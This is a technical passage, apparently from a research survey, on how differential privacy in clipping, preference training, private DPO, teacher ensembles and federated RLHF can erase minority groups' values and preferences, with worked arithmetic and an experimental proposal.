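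Group-specific clipping is also harder to apply to text, because web pages rarely state the writer's background. A developer would have to guess it with a classifier, which can be unreliable, as Deas and colleagues found for African-American English. Classification errors could then loosen the clipping bound for many of the wrong documents. Labels also help only the groups that someone has thought to list. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work adapt clipping to individual examples, so that a model could be fair to minorities that nobody has identified.

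Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a limited exception for this kind of data. It lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The exception does not obviously cover a company that labels web text by dialect to train a general-purpose language model. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models.

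Individual privacy values partly avoid the problem, since they can identify badly protected examples without group labels. Yu and colleagues cut the extra computing time for CIFAR-10 from more than seven hours to under three seconds by rounding the gradient lengths. The values depend on private data, so a developer can't publish them as they are, but it could safely give each person their own value or publish averages with a little noise added.

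### Should exposure count as unfairness?

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, argues that a group's exposure is itself a harm, and that groups with more exposure should receive more benefit in return. The proposed measure divides one by the other:

score(g) = share of g that gets a positive prediction / overfitting gap for g

The overfitting gap is how much more accurate the model is on the group's training records than on new records. It stands for privacy risk, because a model that does much better on its training data is easier to attack. Naidu sets a minimum of 0.001 for the gap to avoid dividing by zero, and calls a model fair when all groups have the same score. The measure does not count accuracy lost to DP as a harm.

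One of Naidu's experiments used about 38,000 online biographies of professors and nurses. Without DP, the model gave the higher-status label, professor, to 86% of men and 33% of women. Women were also more exposed, with an overfitting gap of 4.5 points compared with 2.9 for men. The resulting scores were about 29 for men and 7.5 for women.

The measure can rate a model as less fair even when privacy improves for both groups. At ε = 1, the overfitting gaps fell to 0.5 points for men and 0.7 for women, so both groups were much less exposed. But dividing by such small numbers makes the scores very large, and the difference between them grew from 22 to 236, making the model ten times less fair by this measure. The ratio between the scores would be a more sensible comparison. It would be about 4 without DP and about 3 at ε = 1, if the share of positive predictions stayed roughly the same. Naidu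 warns against comparing the size of the difference across datasets, but uses it to rank privacy budgets within one. On Adult, the model without DP ranked as the fairest for race.

Naidu also reports that African-Americans in COMPAS were doubly disadvantaged, because they received more predictions of re-arrest and had greater exposure. The evidence for greater exposure is weak. At ε = 10, the average overfitting gap was 0.61 points for African-Americans and 0.63 for everyone else, and at ε = 5 it was 0.65 for both. The difference in scores at those budgets therefore comes mainly from the predictions, which ordinary fairness measures already cover.

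Naidu prefers compensation partly because DP-SGD offers no way to control how much a model memorises from each group. DP-SGD-S does offer some control, so equalising exposure directly may be more practical than Naidu assumes. Compensation also seems poorly suited to language models, because describing somebody's culture more accurately does not undo the leak of their medical history.

Measures of disparate impact can also favour weaker privacy. In *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated a company that wants accuracy and two regulators, one limiting unfairness and the other limiting ε. In one simulation, the company used DPSGD-Global-Adapt on MNIST, and the fairness regulator measured how much more DP reduced accuracy on 8s than on 2s. When the regulators imposed no penalties, the company was fairer than required but exceeded the limit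 on ε. A model trained without DP would have no disparate impact by this measure, so a regulator that wants small groups to have both accuracy and privacy has to enforce limits on both disparate impact and ε.

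## What happens to minority values when preference training is private?

Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, but preference training relies on people's judgements, and groups can reasonably disagree. The usual method fits one model to everybody's judgements, so it can lose a minority's preferences even without privacy protections. Differential privacy then adds noise, which does the most damage to groups that supplied few judgements. The two most detailed sets of experiments on private preference training report only average results, so they do not show what happens to small groups.

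### From judgements to a reward model

Preference training usually starts with pairs of answers. A person reads a prompt and two possible answers, often written by a language model, and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model on these choices. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

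P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same formula but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

Suppose 90% of the judgements come from a majority in which 90% of people prefer A, and 10% come from a minority in which 90% prefer B. Overall, 82% of the choices favour A, and the reward model's best-fitting scores for A and B differ by ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52. The scores would be the same if there were no groups and 82% of people preferred A, so the reward model does not record that a minority consistently prefers B.

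The next stage exaggerates the difference. In theory, it multiplies the original odds of A over B by e^(1.52/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, a model that started with even odds would write B about once in four million answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this amplification of majority views as preference collapse. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but it moves the model in the same direction.

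Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a distinctive group by at least a certain amount. Let φ be the reward model's parameters when it fits everybody, and φ_u the parameters that would fit group u alone. Then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ d · (1 − η_u) / (4D)

where η_u is the group's share of the judgements, d measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe each answer. In the example, 1 − η_u is 0.9 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, so the minimum mismatch is nine times larger for the minority. A second theorem extends this to the finished language model. Chakraborty and colleagues call it an impossibility result, but it sets a minimum loss and does not prove that a minority gets nothing. It also assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

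To test the effect, researchers had GPT-4 play people from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on judgements from both groups in different proportions. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
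| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority was only twice as large as the minority, the model did slightly worse than guessing on the minority's preferences. At 10:1, it usually picked the answer the minority had rejected. Real groups probably agree with each other more often than these simulated ones, so real minorities might lose less.

Real people do disagree about what they want from AI, however. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed descriptions of ideal AI behaviour by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Of those who wanted truthfulness, some wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion, and a few unpopular views. A choice between two answers shows which one a person preferred but not these reasons. The respondents were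 all English-speaking crowdworkers, so the full range of views is presumably wider.

### What counts as representing different values?

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment. To illustrate them, suppose that 60% of a country thinks shops should open on Sundays, 30% thinks they should close, and 10% thinks only small shops should open.

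An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so its reply would cover all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as a churchgoer's or a shop worker's. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so about one reply in ten would favour opening only small shops.

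Private preference training could affect these abilities differently. To present the small-shops position, a model only needs to have learned that the position exists and is reasonable, which may have happened in pretraining. To answer as a member of a small community, it needs to have learned that community's views on many questions. To match the 10% share, it needs an accurate estimate of that share, and noise makes the estimate less accurate.

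Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that ordinary preference training already reduces distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) show in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that overall figures can also hide errors about particular groups. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose A, so a model could reverse the two figures and still match the overall share of 50%.

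Some research already aims to cover a broad range of perspectives. For instance, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several. But among 29 papers that stated both a form of pluralism and a population to measure it against, Wu and Bodhwani found none that tested Overton pluralism separately for countries or subgroups.

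### Randomising people's choices

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that a person's choice between two answers to a political or ethical question can reveal their beliefs or group membership. The prompts and answers are often public or machine-written, so the paper's method protects only the choice.

The simplest way to make preference training private is randomised response. Before training, a program keeps each choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and reverses it otherwise. At ε = 1, it keeps 73.1% of choices and reverses 26.9%, so nobody can be sure what a particular person chose. The privacy unit is one choice, so if somebody makes 100 choices that all reveal the same belief, the privacy loss for that belief could reach ε = 100.

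Suppose that 90% of people in each of two groups prefer A. One group supplies 100 comparisons and the other 10,000. After randomisation, the expected share for A in both groups is

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 68.5%

A developer who knows the reversal rate can correct for it:

estimated share = (observed share − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269)

On average, this recovers the true 90%, but dividing by 0.462 also more than doubles any random error in the observed share. The table shows the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate.

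| | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error without privacy | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Standard error at ε = 1, after correction | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Privacy multiplies the standard error by about 3.3 in both groups, so 100 private comparisons are about as informative as 9 non-private ones, and 10,000 are about as informative as 890. That leaves plenty of information about the large group but not about the small one.

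If 90% of the small group share a view, it would survive, since the estimate would rarely fall below 70%. A less united group could lose its view. If 60% prefer A, the small group's estimate has a standard error of 0.11 and points to the wrong answer about 18% of the time, compared with 2% without privacy. The large group's choices are equally noisy, but it has enough of them to average out the noise, so its standard error is about 0.011 and its estimate would almost never be wrong.

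Leaving out the correction can make a model look more pluralistic than it is. In the earlier majority-minority example, randomisation lowers the share of labels favouring A from 82% to 65%. In theory, the trained model would write B about once in 450 answers instead of once in four million. But it would also become less decisive on questions where everybody agrees, including whether an answer is dangerous. The extra variety comes from reversed labels and contains no new information about what the minority wants.

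### More accurate noise

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO to protect choices without biasing the training. In DPO, each comparison moves the model along a single direction, which depends only on the text of the prompt and answers. The person's choice determines which way the model moves and how far. The distance is proportional to ψ, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model still leans towards the rejected answer. Reversing the choice changes ψ to ψ − 1, so PrivDPO has to hide only which of these two numbers is the true one. It replaces ψ with

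- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

At the start of training, ψ = 0.5. With ε = 1, the model moves 1.08 units towards the chosen answer 73.1% of the time and the same distance away from it 26.9% of the time. On average, it moves 0.5 units towards the chosen answer, the same as in ordinary DPO.

The researchers trained several models on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. The table shows how often two models with three billion parameters each favoured the answer people had preferred in new comparisons.

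| Method | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 58.6% | 59.0% |

PrivDPO at ε = 1 came close to ordinary DPO. DP-SGD, which also protects the text of the prompts and answers, did much worse, reaching only 55% on Qwen2.5 even at ε = 16. PrivDPO also almost eliminated memorisation of people's choices. Ordinary DPO improved an attacker's guesses about these choices by 9.8 percentage points more on training comparisons than on new ones. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points.

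These averages could hide a large loss for a minority. If a group supplied 2% of the test comparisons and accuracy on them fell from 65% to 50%, overall accuracy would drop by only 0.3 points. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy varied by around 1 point between runs, so a drop this small would go unnoticed. Their analysis also gives reason to expect larger errors for small groups, because the random part of PrivDPO's error shrinks only as the number of comparisons grows.

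### Private reward models and policies

A developer can instead use DP-SGD when training the reward model and the policy, which is the language model that learns from it. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, describe their work as the first to apply DP to this process. They divided the private data into three separate parts and used DP-SGD at every stage:

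1. They fine-tuned a language model on examples of the task.
2. They trained a reward model on people's choices.
3. They trained the language model to earn high rewards on new prompts.

Protecting the last stage alone would not have been enough. The usual privacy calculation for DP-SGD relies on each training step using a small random sample of the data, but if the reward model were not private, every step in the final stage would depend on the whole set of choices.

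In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the average reward for the largest version of GPT-2 used rose from −0.06 before fine-tuning to 1.06 at ε = 4, compared with 1.49 without privacy. For the medium version, it rose from 0.11 to 0.92, compared with 1.76 without privacy. Private training therefore improved the reward, but by substantially less than training without privacy.

The experiment did not measure results for different groups of readers. It scored all the summaries with one non-private reward model, so the scores would also miss any minority preference that the model had failed to learn. In other tasks, DP-SGD often reduces accuracy more for small groups, and the same could happen with preferences.

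Others have since extended this approach. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a private optimiser for both RLHF and DPO. *PrivMedChat* (2026) applies DP-SGD throughout the training of a medical chatbot, including its reward model, which learns to score physicians' answers above those of non-experts. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) studies the theory of protecting only the reward-learning stage.

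### Noisy votes among separate models

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds noise to models' votes rather than to gradients. A developer splits the private data into k separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on the label for each item in a public dataset, and a program adds random noise to the vote counts before choosing the winning label. A "student" model then learns from the public data and these labels. Each private record influences only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote per item.

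Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021), in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, found that PATE can make accuracy less equal between groups. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, explain this partly through the chance that noise changes the winner of a vote. With two possible labels and a lead of m votes, this chance is

1 − Φ(m / (√2 · σ))

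where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each count, and Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-shaped variable falls below a value. In one of their experiments, 150 teachers voted with σ = 50. If all 150 agree, noise changes the result 1.7% of the time. If they split 90 to 60, it does so about 34% of the time. A group whose members often fall near the boundary between two labels will tend to have closer votes, and therefore more wrong labels.

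More teachers can produce larger leads, as the survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) also notes, but each teacher then has less data. If a group has 300 records, 150 teachers get an average of two each, so they may all learn little about the group. Tran and Fioretto also found that a stronger penalty on large parameters in the student model narrowed the gap between groups, although too strong a penalty lowered accuracy.

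The experiments used financial, census and medical records and photographs of faces. For preferences, PATE has a further problem that does not depend on noise. If a developer splits judgements at random among 150 teachers, and 90% of the judgements come from the majority, every teacher will probably learn the majority's preference. The vote would then be 150 to 0, and the student's training labels would show no disagreement. Giving the minority its own 15 teachers would not help much, because they would lose 135 to 15 and the student would learn only the winning label.

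### Keeping judgements on separate servers

Federated learning can keep a group's judgements away from a central server. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) tested this with a two-billion-parameter model and the Pew Research Center's international opinion surveys. Each country was one participant. The central server sent each participant the model's answers, and a small local model scored how well they matched that country's opinions. The server then combined the countries' scores into one reward.

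The researchers compared four ways for the server to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, the highest, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly. The table shows results for a task in which the model ranked survey answers from most to least popular and was scored on how many it put in the right position. A fairness index of 1 means every country had the same score.

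| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest score | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest score | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the best fairness index and average score. Srewa and colleagues also write that it had the best score for the worst-served country, 0.61, but in their detailed results 0.61 is the average across countries. The worst-served country scored slightly higher with simple averaging than with the adaptive rule.

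The study did not use formal DP. The raw survey data stayed local, but the researchers added no noise and calculated no ε.

Differential privacy (DP) would require more noise for some ways of combining countries' scores than for others. Suppose there are 20 countries, and changing one person's answers could change that country's score by 0.01. The average across countries would change by at most 0.0005, but the lowest score could change by the full 0.01. Hiding that person's influence on the lowest score would therefore take 20 times as much noise as hiding it on the average. A rule that protects the worst-served group has to depend heavily on that group's data, and DP limits that dependence.

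### Do the remedies still work with privacy?

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method that groups people by the choices they make, trains a separate reward model for each group, and then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group has the lowest reward. In a small test, 80% of simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences do not conflict.

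In a larger test with GPT-4 playing the users, the method's answers beat the original model's 55.6% to 60.0% of the time for the second group in each of three datasets. A single reward model trained on the groups in a 10:1 ratio scored 45.0% to 46.0%, but the new method seems to have used equal numbers from both groups. With equal numbers, a single reward model scored 52.0% to 54.0%, so the method itself probably added between 2 and 8 points. Even those figures are uncertain because the test used only 50 prompts.

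Training separate reward models need not use up more of the privacy budget, because every model can use the full ε if each person's judgements go into only one of them. But each model then has less data to average out the noise. Each also has to learn the preferences that all groups share, such as clear writing, from its own small dataset.

Sorting people into groups privately may be harder. Suppose a majority has 9,900 people, a minority has 100, and the two groups prefer opposite answers to every question. Each person answers 11 questions and follows their group's preference 90% of the time. A program assigns each person to the group whose preferences match most of their answers.

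Without privacy protection, the program puts about 3 majority members in the minority group, and 97% of the group are actual minority members. With randomised response at ε = 1 for each answer, it puts about 10% of people in the wrong group, so the minority group contains about 960 people from the majority and only 90 from the minority. A reward model trained on that group would mostly learn the majority's preferences.

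Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models so that, for any pair of answers, the share of models that score the first answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. The method needs neither group labels nor the identities of the people who judged the answers. But it relies on measuring how divided people are on each pair, and privacy makes that hard. If five people judge a pair and opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the estimated share is 0.22 without privacy and 0.48 at ε = 1. Training can average out this error over many pairs, but a view that appears in only a few of them could be lost.

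Their measure of success, the average squared difference between the two shares, also penalizes the loss of a minority only lightly. If 10% of people always disagree with the other 90%, a set of models that ignores them completely has an error of only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove models that disagree unusually often with the population without making the match much worse. This could keep out extreme views, but in this example it could also remove the only model that represents the minority.

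Weighting groups differently, as the adaptive rule for federated training does, has the same drawbacks as group-specific clipping. It needs group labels, and it gives more influence to the groups that are hardest to protect.

Another option is to collect fewer private judgements. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) describes a method in which a pretrained model infers how a group would answer a set of questions by searching for the answers that best predict one another. These answers then serve as examples in the prompt. For national opinions, the method predicted the most common survey answer 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers.

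This approach requires no new human judgements, but it depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Predictions improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and became worse for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues found that groups with little pretraining data benefited least. For those groups, asking people the questions the model was least certain about worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary questions. Choosing questions this way could reduce each person's total privacy loss, but it would probably work less well after private pretraining if the model had learned less about small groups.

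### A decisive experiment

To test whether DP erases minority values, researchers would need judgements from people who agree to state their group, on some questions where the groups agree and some where they disagree. They could then train models with and without DP, choosing suitable settings for each method and varying ε and the number of judgements from the smallest group.

A single reward model may lose the minority's preferences even when it is trained without privacy protections, so separate reward models or a calibrated set would be a better non-private baseline.

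The researchers should report results for every group, including how often the model predicts its choices, how faithfully it answers from the group's perspective, and how closely its answers match the group's range of opinions. Two further models would help to explain any loss:

- **A non-private model trained on fewer judgements**, chosen so that its average accuracy equals the private model's. If the minority does equally badly with this model, the private model's problem is probably a shortage of information, which more judgements could fix. If the minority does worse only with DP, clipping or noise is doing additional harm.
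- **A non-private model trained without the minority's judgements.** If the private model represents the minority no better than this one, DP has erased what the minority's judgements would have taught it.

The test set would also have to include enough people from small groups. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 65% to 60%, the researchers would need roughly 1,500 test comparisons from each group.
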